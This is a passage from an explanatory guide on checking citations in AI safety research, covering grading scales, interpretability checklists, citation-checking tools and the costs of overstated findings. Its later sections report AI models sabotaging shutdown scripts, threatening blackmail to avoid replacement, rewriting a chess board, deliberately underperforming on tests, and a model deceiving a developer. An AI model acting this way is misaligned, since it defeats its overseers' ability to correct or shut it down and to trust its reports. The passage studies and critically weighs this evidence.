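A sentence with several claims gets a grade for each, and the worst grade becomes the grade for the whole sentence. The six-category scale from He and colleagues uses a similar rule and puts the most serious error first. It treats over-generalisation as a minor error if the source clearly supports at least part of the claim. That is reasonable for an audit of a journal, but a safety argument may depend entirely on the part that the source doesn't support. After grading, it therefore helps to ask whether the argument would still work if the sentence were replaced with one that the source supports.

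People can apply such scales fairly consistently if they prepare. He et al. revised their guidelines over several pilot rounds, and their three annotators reached an agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The annotators who judged Sarol et al.'s test citations reached only 0.31. The two groups worked on different material, so preparation may not explain the whole difference.

### Questions for experiments on model internals

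The verb deserves the most attention. Joshi and colleagues sorted the field's common verbs by the rung of Pearl's causal ladder they imply, so a reader can look up which rung a verb belongs to.

| What the researchers did | Wording this supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activations, for example with a probe | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from" | "encodes", "represents" |
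| Changed the activations, for example by patching | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | "computes", "controls", "the circuit" |

Hedging a verb doesn't move it to another row. "The model may encode honesty" is more tentative than "the model encodes honesty", but both make a claim about the same thing, and Joshi and colleagues coded them on the same rung. They found that well-matched papers tend to use verbs that describe how a method performed. For example, "probes fail to generalise" reports a result without suggesting anything about how the model thinks.

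After checking the verb, a reader should ask what the researchers compared their result with. Comparison with a simple baseline can show that the method added nothing, and running the method on a network with random weights can show that it was picking up something other than what the network had learned. The reader should then check whether the finding held when the researchers changed the prompts, the data or the way they intervened.

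The word "the" needs checking even when it refers to a direction in activation space. A concept may span several dimensions, so probes trained on different datasets can find different directions that each capture part of it. Finding one of them would support the phrase "a direction that predicts honesty in these texts", but "the honesty direction" implies that there are no others.

Negative results are just as easy to stretch. Removing a component may have no effect because other components compensate for it or, as Lin and Liu point out, because the information is spread over many components.

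### Questions for theorems

A reader who can't follow a proof can still read the theorem and the definitions before it. The first step is to replace each everyday word in the citing sentence with the paper's definition. If the paper defines "safe" as "causes no harm on any possible input", the sentence should still make sense with that phrase in place of "safe".

The order of the quantifiers matters too. Compare

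∀ checker ∃ program: the checker fails on the program

∃ program ∀ checker: the checker fails on the program

Rice's theorem implies the first line, but the second is false. In English, both can be written as "there is always a program that can't be checked".

Other questions concern the distance between the theorem and the system in the citing sentence:

- Does the system meet the assumptions, and has anyone shown that it does?
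- How much time and memory do the participants have in the proof?
- Is the result about the hardest case, the average case or every case?
- Does it still apply when realistic numbers replace the symbols?
- Has the writer reversed it? A proof that one kind of system can be verified doesn't show that other kinds can't.

A symbol should also keep the same meaning from the definitions to the end of the proof. Guerzhoy found the gap in the Ingenia theorem by noticing that *D* stood for human behaviour in one place and for a much wider set of distributions in another.

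### A worked check

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers should disclose their assumptions, and they use *Towards Monosemanticity* as an example. They write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to individual features "in GPT-2" and "assumed those features were atomic and monosemantic". An atomic feature can't be broken down into simpler ones, and a monosemantic feature stands for a single concept. Lin and Liu add that the assumptions they list for such papers were not formally stated.

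The claim contains five statements to check against the source: the study attributed behaviour to individual features, the model was GPT-2, the study assumed that features were monosemantic, it assumed that features were atomic, and it did not formally state either assumption.

| Claim | What the source contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The study attributed behaviour to individual features. | When the researchers switched off a feature for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. | Supported |
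| The model was GPT-2. | The researchers trained their own transformer, with one layer and 512 internal units. | Contradicted |
| They assumed that features were monosemantic. | They tested this, in detail for a few features, and claimed that features were "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". | Unsupported |
| They assumed that features were atomic. | They reported that features split into finer ones as the dictionary grew. | Contradicted |
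| They did not formally state these assumptions. | They discuss the issues in several places but give no formal list. | Supported |

The model is the easiest detail to check. Bricken and colleagues specify a one-layer transformer in the summary at the top of their paper, whereas even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. In Anthropic's follow-up, Templeton and colleagues also describe the earlier model as "a small one-layer transformer". Lin and Liu discuss two other studies in the same section that did use versions of GPT-2, so they may have mixed up the names.

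A reader who checks a citation against a summary instead of the paper could miss a mistake that the summary repeats. Bronsdon, in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, a blog post for the software company Galileo, says the study examined layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, but the model that Bricken and colleagues studied has no layer 6.

The word "assumed" takes longer to check. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but it accounted for 81% of the places where the Arabic feature was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. This tests whether the feature stands for one thing, but it was a favourable case, since the researchers say they picked features that were easy to analyse this way. The evidence for most features was less exact, so "unsupported" seems a fairer grade than "contradicted".

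The source is clearer on atomicity, which Bricken and colleagues treated as an open question. A dictionary of 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 entries had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features might underlie these results, but they also wrote that finding the correct number "may not be well-posed".

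Naming the wrong model does little harm to Lin and Liu's argument, which is about what authors disclose and would apply to a model of any size. The mistake would do more harm in a paper about scale. Bricken and colleagues warned that their results are less likely to carry over to deeper models, because a feature's effect on the output is nearly linear in a one-layer model. A writer who copied "in GPT-2" would present a result about a toy model as one about a real language model.

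The mistake about assumptions matters more, because it concerns what Lin and Liu set out to measure. In their audit of ten papers, they record Bricken and colleagues as stating no assumptions explicitly and offering no test or sensitivity analysis. But Bricken and colleagues vary the size of the dictionary, compare two separately trained models and repeat the analysis on a model with scrambled weights. Another coder could reasonably have chosen "partial" on both counts. That would raise the number of papers with some discussion of assumptions from six to seven, and the number with some sensitivity analysis from three to four. It would not change Lin and Liu's main finding, that none of the ten papers has a section devoted to identification assumptions.

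### Three checklists for reviewers

The procedure so far compares one paper with another. A reviewer also has to compare a paper's claims with its own evidence, and three of the position papers discussed earlier include tools for this.

Joshi and colleagues offer a form with seven entries for each claim. In the first four, the author states what was measured, which rung of the ladder the method reaches, which rung the claim needs, and whether the method reaches that far. If it doesn't, the author has to add an experiment or choose a weaker verb. The other three entries are the alternatives not ruled out, the variations tried, and the range over which the result applies, such as one small model and one point of English grammar. Reviewers should agree beforehand on what "encodes" means, because Joshi and colleagues classify it in two ways.

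Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm for papers that make causal claims. Authors should state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if it is, name the strategy that supports it. They should then list each assumption in a numbered section, with reasons for believing it. For each core assumption, they must report a test, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the assumptions were wrong. Lin and Liu want conferences to add this to their submission checklists.

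They illustrate the norm with a well-known 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, who used patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Under the norm, Wang and colleagues would have had to state their assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda later showed that some patches do something very like this. If the assumption had been stated, a reviewer could have asked about it before publication.

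Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence in research on humanlike misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to being shut down, and suggest what each level is good enough for.

| Level | What it shows | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model does this, at this rate, in this test. | Monitoring, further study or disclosure in a model's documentation |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably causes harm or another safety-relevant effect in a realistic setting. | Restrictions on use, or regulation |
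| Causal-mechanistic | This factor causes the behaviour, and the researchers tested other explanations. | A safety case that has to hold in new conditions |

A study can meet one level without meeting another. For example, it can show what causes a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does any harm. Gupta and colleagues also accept that the right threshold depends on whether a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm. They object to authors who describe behavioural evidence in terms of motives. In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. A later investigation traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task, which weakens the case for calling it self-preservation.

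Their checklist has several dozen items, from defining the behaviour in measurable terms to a closing paragraph on what the evidence does not establish. Two experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely, show why some of the fussier items are there. Gupta and colleagues took a fixed set of model outputs and changed only the settings of the language model that judged them, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Citing a rate of 6% as a sign that bad training data corrupted a model could therefore mislead, because the rate depends on the judge's settings and harmless data can produce a similar one.

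The three tools catch different problems.

| Problem | Joshi and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe result worded as "the model computes refusal" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patch that works through an idle pathway | Only if the author thinks of it | Yes, as a listed assumption | Possibly, through checks for other explanations |
| A misbehaviour rate that depends on the judge | Possibly, under variations tried | No | Yes |
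| A citation that names the wrong model | No | No | No |

None of the three would have caught the "in GPT-2" error, because they all concern an author's own results. They do make the next writer's job easier, since an entry reading "one-layer model, not tested on deeper ones" is hard to misquote by accident.

They also differ in how much work they take. An author who knows the experiment could probably fill in the form from Joshi and colleagues within minutes for each claim. Lin and Liu's norm requires a new section and perhaps a new experiment, although an author can satisfy part of it with one sentence saying what would count as evidence against an assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could turn into boilerplate. The checklist from Gupta and colleagues takes the most work, since it can require repeated runs, reworded prompts and human labels. The firmest timings are for language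 models rather than people. Joshi and colleagues had eight models code 186 claims, which took each model between 20 and 90 minutes and cost about $139 in total. But the models often disagreed, as the spread in their gap rates showed.

For a reviewer with one afternoon, the form is the most useful way to check any paper on model internals. The evidence levels are more useful for a policy document, where the reviewer has to judge whether a finding is strong enough to support the decision based on it.

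### Which citations to check first

Carefully checking a paper's 200 citations at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, and few reviewers will do that. He et al. suggest starting with citations that support central conclusions, numbers, choices of method or claims with serious practical consequences.

A quick way to find the citations to check first is to write the paper's argument as a short list of premises and mark the citations that a premise depends on. In a paper that proposes a deception monitor, that might be four or five out of 200. Background citations can wait, unless the argument depends on one of them more than its place in the introduction suggests.

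Among the citations that matter, a misreading is most likely when the writer is citing outside their own field, cites a review for somebody else's experiment, or uses a strong verb without giving a model, number or condition. A very famous paper is also worth opening, because writers may have learned what it "shows" from one another rather than from the paper itself.

A reviewer who wants to know how careful the author was overall should also check a random sample of citations. If 17% of the citations were wrong, in line with the medical average, 20 random checks would turn up at least one error about 98% of the time (1 − 0.83²⁰). But finding no errors in 20 checks would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

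### How automated checkers work

Software could in principle check all 200, but some tools called citation checkers only check whether the cited paper exists as described. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that compares a reference's title, authors and other details with published records and scores the match from 0 to 10. *CiteAudit* (2026) is a benchmark for such tools. These tools can expose an invented reference, but a perfect score doesn't show that the paper supports the claim it is cited for.

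Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more steps. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that goes through a whole manuscript. It picks out the sentences with citations, works out which part of each sentence belongs to which reference, and looks for a free copy of each source. An earlier design found the relevant passages by cutting the source into overlapping groups of three sentences, ranking them by similarity of meaning and by shared words, and keeping the best few. The current version gives the full text to a language model, which returns both the passages and a verdict of "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information".

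A language model can catch fewer citation errors when it is given the whole paper than when it is given only the relevant sentences. In tests by Sarol and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 51% of known errors when their software first selected five relevant sentences, but only 25% when they gave it the full article. Overall accuracy was the same both times, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

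He and his colleagues also found that the wording of the query matters. Their system rewrites the citing claim before it searches, as in the first step of the procedure above. This raised the share of human-chosen evidence sentences that the search found from 50% to 64%. All 18 classifiers they tried gave better verdicts with the rewritten claim.

### How accurate they are

Many of these tests report macro F1, for which a perfect score is 1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the tool is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all the verdicts, so rare kinds of error count as much as correct citations, which are more common.

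| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sarol and colleagues (2025) | Find known errors in biomedical citations | 51% found, with 69% overall accuracy |
| He and colleagues (2026) | Sort 144 citations into accurate, minor error and major error | Best macro F1 of 0.69 |
| Mocan and colleagues (2026) | Judge 145 citations in eight manuscripts | 71% accuracy |

*Peerify* (2026) covers a related task, judging whether a peer reviewer's statements about a paper are true. On the parts of the benchmark where a reader needs only the reviewed paper to check the statements, the best language models reached a macro F1 of 0.45 to 0.50.

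The tool scored 71%, which is lower than a program would have scored by always answering "supported". The human annotator apparently marked 118 of the 145 citations as supported, so that program would have scored 81%, but it would never have flagged a bad citation. When the tool disagreed with the annotator, it was usually more cautious. It answered "partially supported" for 25 citations that the annotator had accepted, and some of the reviewers who tried it complained that minor differences in terminology could cause this.

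Stretched citations belong in the "partially supported" category, where tests of citation-checking tools are weakest. On one set of biomedical citations, the same verdicts from Mocan and colleagues' tool scored 72% if "partially supported" counted as "supported" and 32% if it counted as "not enough information". The higher figure measures whether the tool can tell a broadly relevant source from a wrong one, which is easier than noticing that a writer has dropped a condition.

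Finding the right passage is still a bottleneck. The same tool located it 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% of the time in full papers. In a test on 100 citations, the tool's judging step was right about 72% of the time when people supplied the passages, but only 59–64% when it used passages its earlier stages had found. Even with claims and evidence prepared by people, the best model in the study by He and colleagues reached only 0.75.

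Most of these tests used small or older models, partly to save money. Stronger models would probably do better, but they would still need the source's full text. Mocan and colleagues' tool found full text for 57.6% of 992 references. The figure was 86% in computer science but 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine, so a checker may do well on interpretability papers but miss the sources of older theorems that safety writers cite. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. For some paywalled papers, the tool retrieved only the first pages and reported "not supported" when it should have reported that it couldn't read the rest.

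A chatbot that can't open the sources can mislead, because it may give a verdict anyway. When Nakken and colleagues asked ChatGPT to apply their grading scale, it couldn't open the papers, so it rated the citations from what it described as well-established knowledge. A second tool, OpenEvidence, could read medical papers but couldn't apply the scale.

Two features of the newer systems could make them miss the errors this reference covers. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a checker that reads the abstract first and opens the full paper only if the abstract isn't enough to judge the citation. This saves time, but if the abstract overclaims, a citation that repeats the overclaim will pass. The rewriting step used by He and colleagues removes generalisations that the citing author added, so that the software checks only what the source should support. If one of those generalisations overstates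 the result, the software may delete it before it starts checking.

Citations written by language models also need checking. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues, who found that between 50% and 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. It also describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside one such system and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation therefore doesn't show that the model drew on the source.

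Even so, the tools are worth running because they take little money or time. Checking a citation costs just over one US cent, according to He and colleagues, and Mocan and colleagues' tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. The software is most useful for suggesting a passage, which the reader can then read in the source along with the paragraphs around it. Searching the source for the exact words also shows whether the software made the passage up. A warning is a reason to check the citation, but a verdict of "supported" is weaker evidence than it seems. If 34 of 200 citations were wrong and a tool caught half of them, it would still pass the other 17. The reviewers who tested Mocan and colleagues' tool were reluctant to accept a "supported" verdict without checking it themselves.

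### What authors can do

A citation is much easier to check when the writer says where in the source to look. With "Irving and colleagues (2018), Theorem 1", the reader can go straight to the statement and its assumptions instead of searching the whole paper. For an experiment, the writer can give a page, section or table number. Writers who cite preprints should also give the version, because a theorem or definition may change between versions.

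Finding the location forces the writer to open the source, which is probably the greater benefit. Copying the supporting sentence into a private file, with its scope conditions and a grade, takes little extra effort. Lin and Liu published a similar record for each paper in their audit, with a summary, the location of the evidence and a justification for the codes. Such records don't prevent every error, as their mistake about GPT-2 shows, but they let other people find and challenge errors.

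Authors can protect their results by saying what readers should not cite them for. Gupta and colleagues require a short paragraph on what the evidence doesn't establish, even for the most modest behavioural claim. The last entry on the form from Joshi and colleagues serves a similar purpose in one line. In the geography example, the team could write, "This result should not be cited as evidence that probes detect lies, because we did not test any." A later writer can't tell from a vaguer warning, such as "further work is needed", which claims the result doesn't support.

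Authors should put the warning in the same sentence as the number people will want to quote, as Joshi and colleagues did with their gap rate. They should also read their title as an outsider would, since some readers will read only the title.

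## What stretched results cost the field, and what excess caution costs

Stretched results can draw researchers to a problem that turns out not to exist, lead officials to rely on a weak finding, make one result look like several, and damage trust when the claims are corrected. Gupta and colleagues warn of misdirected research, poor policy and lost credibility, but they argue that these harms occur without measuring them. Older fields offer better evidence, and one of them, the attempt to teach language to apes, has become part of the argument about AI.

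### Washoe, Koko and Nim

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and by 1978 Patterson was claiming that language was no longer unique to humans.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how ape-language research went wrong. The researchers raised the animals almost as their own children, interpreted the signs themselves and wrote down the most impressive ones. They didn't work out how often sign combinations would occur by chance. When Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, she might have been naming the swan, or she might have made the two signs separately because she could see both water and a bird.

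Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, recorded every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders, as one would expect from an animal that had learned that more signing brings more food. Terrace published these results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

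Some researchers dispute this history. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* argues that later work, especially with a chimpanzee called Kanzi, suggests a basic understanding of grammar. In *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, a researcher who taught a parrot to name objects and colours writes that every such project succeeded to some extent. According to *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, later writers made the opposite error when they treated the failures of a few traumatised animals as proof that great apes can't produce words, although they can.

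### The comparison with AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same faults in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its findings.

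A well-known anecdote in AI safety writing comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get him to solve a CAPTCHA. Writers who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website on the model's behalf.

In a study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not that they would underperform without one. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's claim that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

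They also suspect that some findings are alarming only because of the story around them. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between the two. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be doing the same thing, but people associate only the shutdown case with human extinction.

Researchers whose experiments the paper criticised agreed with much of this, including the need for better controls. Their main objection was that experiments have different purposes. Testers looking for failures want to disprove a claim such as "this model never blackmails anyone", and one clear case is enough. The researchers also defended words such as "wants" and "believes", because if a model is playing a character with goals, those goals may be the simplest accurate description of its behaviour.

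The objection about purposes is sound, but it doesn't justify every use of the results. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace the AI system and was having an affair. Most of the models sometimes threatened to expose him. *Fortune* reported this under the headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The experiment disproves the claim that models never blackmail, but the 96% rate comes from a scenario that researchers built to produce blackmail. A forum discussion, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts to get this behaviour from Claude. He was surprised that the same prompts then worked on other companies' models, which suggests that the weakness isn't unique to Claude.

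*Lessons from a Chimp* contains errors of its own. It first reports that when models used a hint to answer a question, their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Later it says that models *failed* to mention the hint 20–30% of the time, which makes the finding look much weaker. It also says that none of the primary studies it quotes as evidence of scheming seems to have been formally peer reviewed. But one of those it cites on unfaithful reasoning, by Miles Turpin and colleagues, appeared at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS in 2023.

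### The shutdown experiments

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI, reported that some models avoid being switched off. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. A model could allow the shutdown or disable the shutdown script and carry on.

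Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when researchers told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 when they left that instruction out. An article in Small Wars Journal used the higher figure as evidence of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation" that could endanger military missions.

Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.

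Secondary accounts differ on what happened when Palisade told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad writes that resistance fell to 2%, whereas Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that it rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test. A reader who saw only one figure would get the wrong idea of how well clear instructions work.

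Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to prioritise. They told three models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. As Thorstad recounts, the resistance disappeared, even when the researchers added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down. The models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

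Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive, not that models have no such drive. Palisade's researchers didn't think they had found such a drive either. They considered survival a possible explanation, but thought it most likely that some models "learn to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions", as Live Science quotes them.

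The two groups therefore agreed about the likely cause, but AI safety researchers still disagree about how worrying the behaviour is. Some point out that almost any goal is harder for a system to reach once it is switched off, so a capable system could resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, which is the danger they had predicted. Others are reassured that a clearer instruction removed the behaviour, because this suggests that people can still set a model's priorities in plain language.

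Little of this reached the headlines. Live Science put "survival drive" in its headline, though the article included Palisade's preferred explanation. The Week hedged in its title, *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*, but wrote in its first sentence that some models "are learning to fight for their survival". ARY News left out the hedge in its headline, *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025).

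### Evidence for each cost

The clearest case of misdirected effort comes from another branch of animal research. A landmark paper in *Science* reported that vervet monkeys' alarm calls carry meaning much like words, which inspired a long search for language-like abilities in other species. According to *Aping Language*, later work disproved that interpretation, but the research programme continues. In AI safety, researchers at Google DeepMind have speculated that the field put too much effort into sparse autoencoders. Nobody has measured how much work on scheming or shutdown depends on an overstated result.

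There is evidence that weak or disputed findings reach decision-makers, but less evidence that they change decisions. Palisade Research says that it has briefed dozens of policymakers, and that Representative Scott Perry cited its work in a House hearing. Perry said there that the AI had sometimes "chosen" to further its own goals over those of its programmers. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes the entry *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), although the entry describes the events as controlled tests. Neither case shows that anyone passed a law or withheld a product because of the experiments. Thorstad argues that worry about shutdown has already led researchers to propose designs that make AI systems perform much worse. If developers adopted those designs, they would lose that performance, and the loss would be needless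 if the worry is mistaken.

The articles in Live Science, The Week and ARY News all describe the same update from Palisade. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) does too, and relies on *The Guardian* for its account. A reader who found all four articles would still have evidence from only one set of experiments.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems generally resist shutdown, and that a result like Palisade's is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. One such result should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the reader mistakes four reports of it for four independent results, the estimate rises to 90%.

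Evidence about lost trust is mixed. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said *Lessons from a Chimp* showed that scheming tests were based on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written in the paper that they weren't dismissing the risk of scheming, and wanted better methods because they took it seriously. Sacks may have distrusted the tests already, so his remark shows that critics can use a correction against the field, but not that the field lost any trust as a result.

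A field can survive correction. Ape-language research lost its funding, but psychology and neuroscience came through much larger scandals over false positives. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, psychologists responded by registering their plans before collecting data, using larger samples and correcting for multiple tests.

### Fast publication and public review

AI safety researchers often publish first on forums, company websites and social media. Summerfield and colleagues write that much of the work on scheming appears in blog posts or threads, and that even the preprints seldom go through peer review.

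Publishing quickly has benefits. The first shutdown results and the DeepMind reanalysis both came out in 2025, in less time than journals in some fields take to find reviewers. Palisade released transcripts of its runs, so other people could rebuild the test. For a one-week course project, a participant in a BlueDot programme set out to reproduce the experiment and check the explanation independently. Such checks are especially useful when the critics have an interest in the outcome, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda work for the company that makes Gemini, one of the models that had resisted shutdown.

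Public comments can also be a good form of review. In the comments on the DeepMind post, the researchers and their critics found that they disagreed less about the experiment than about what would make an AI system dangerous. Journal readers rarely see such exchanges. But commenters choose what to read, so a famous result may attract dozens of them and an obscure one none. There is also no editor to make the author revise the text. The "survival drive" headlines came after critics had pointed to ambiguous instructions.

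Formal peer review doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the medical journals with high rates of citation errors also use it. It would also slow publication. Summerfield and colleagues accept that running every possible control could delay a study until the models it tested were out of date, though they think the field now favours speed too heavily.

Organisations that study AI risk also have reasons to publish striking results. Palisade describes its influence in a fundraising appeal that lists coverage in *Time*, *The Wall Street Journal* and other outlets among the year's achievements. Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) that research on AI evading human control was now plentiful and that the field needed people who could explain it to the public. None of this shows that the group distorted a result. The group also says in the appeal that demonstrations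 of what a model can do under certain conditions reveal "less than we'd like" about when and why models do it.

Researchers can also speak more boldly to reporters than in their papers. In a 2026 simulation, Claude helped a fictional employee challenge an apparent cover-up after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected its concerns. Anthropic noted that no real incident occurred. Lynch, the lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that it was "clearly an example of AI out of control".

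### The cost of saying too little

Language model researcher Samuel Bowman warned in 2021 that researchers trying to counter hype can mislead people too. They sometimes cite the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. This is also miscitation, because the writer omits which model was tested and when. It leaves readers less prepared for what newer systems can do, and researchers lose credibility when those systems succeed.

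Careful critics can understate a result without getting any fact wrong. Thorstad writes that the problem in the shutdown study lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other 12 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This fairly summarizes the runs in which the researchers told models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted about nine times out of ten, and users won't always include the instruction.

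Thorstad also objects that the models in the study couldn't have caused a catastrophe, or even significant harm. That is a good reason not to cite the study as proof that a future system would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But it would be a bad rule to act only on experiments in which a catastrophe could happen, because nobody can run them safely.

Negative findings need the same care. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. It would be wrong to cite this as proof that such models don't sabotage research, just as it was wrong to infer what all apes can do from a few unhappy chimpanzees.

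Evidence from outside the laboratory has also grown since Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents over six months. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts about scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Researchers didn't stage these incidents, which answers part of the objection to contrived tests.

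But the number is easy to stretch. "Related to scheming" includes acts that went against a user's wishes without concealment. The researchers also searched for posts about scheming, and people tend to post what surprises them, so dividing 698 by 183,000 doesn't give the rate at which AI systems scheme. The researchers found no catastrophic incident.

The AI Security Institute itself has since reported more serious behaviour. According to Semafor, in one of its tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to persuade a real software developer to use it, then claimed this was an innocent mistake. Semafor adds that the institute was testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the model was partly doing what the testers had asked. But anyone who had cited *Lessons from a Chimp* as proof that models don't deceive people would have been badly misinformed.

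### Acting on weak evidence

Some people argue that because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept almost any data as evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that judging evidence by the importance of the outcome leads to groupthink. They are right about the evidence, but that doesn't settle what to do about the risk. People can think a danger is unlikely and still guard against it, as they do when they insure their homes against fire.

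A precaution that costs *c* is worth taking when *pL* > *c*, where *L* is the loss it would prevent and *p* is the probability of that loss. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $10 billion, *p* only has to exceed 0.01%. Someone who puts *p* at 1% should take the precaution even if no study raises that estimate.

Exaggeration does harm when people have to choose between precautions. Suppose the probability of scheming is 1%, and a new study is twice as likely to get its result if the danger is real than if it isn't. The estimate should rise to about 2%. If writers present the result as ten times as strong as it is, readers will put the danger at about 17%. A government that can afford only one precaution might then guard against scheming instead of an equally harmful danger with a probability of 5%.

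High stakes also make it more important to know why a model resists shutdown. If the cause is conflicting instructions, developers can write clearer ones and train models to rank them correctly. If a model did value its own survival, it might ignore those instructions when it mattered, and developers would need a way to switch it off without its cooperation. A cautious company might pay for both fixes, but it can't tell from a headline about a "survival drive" which problem its model has.
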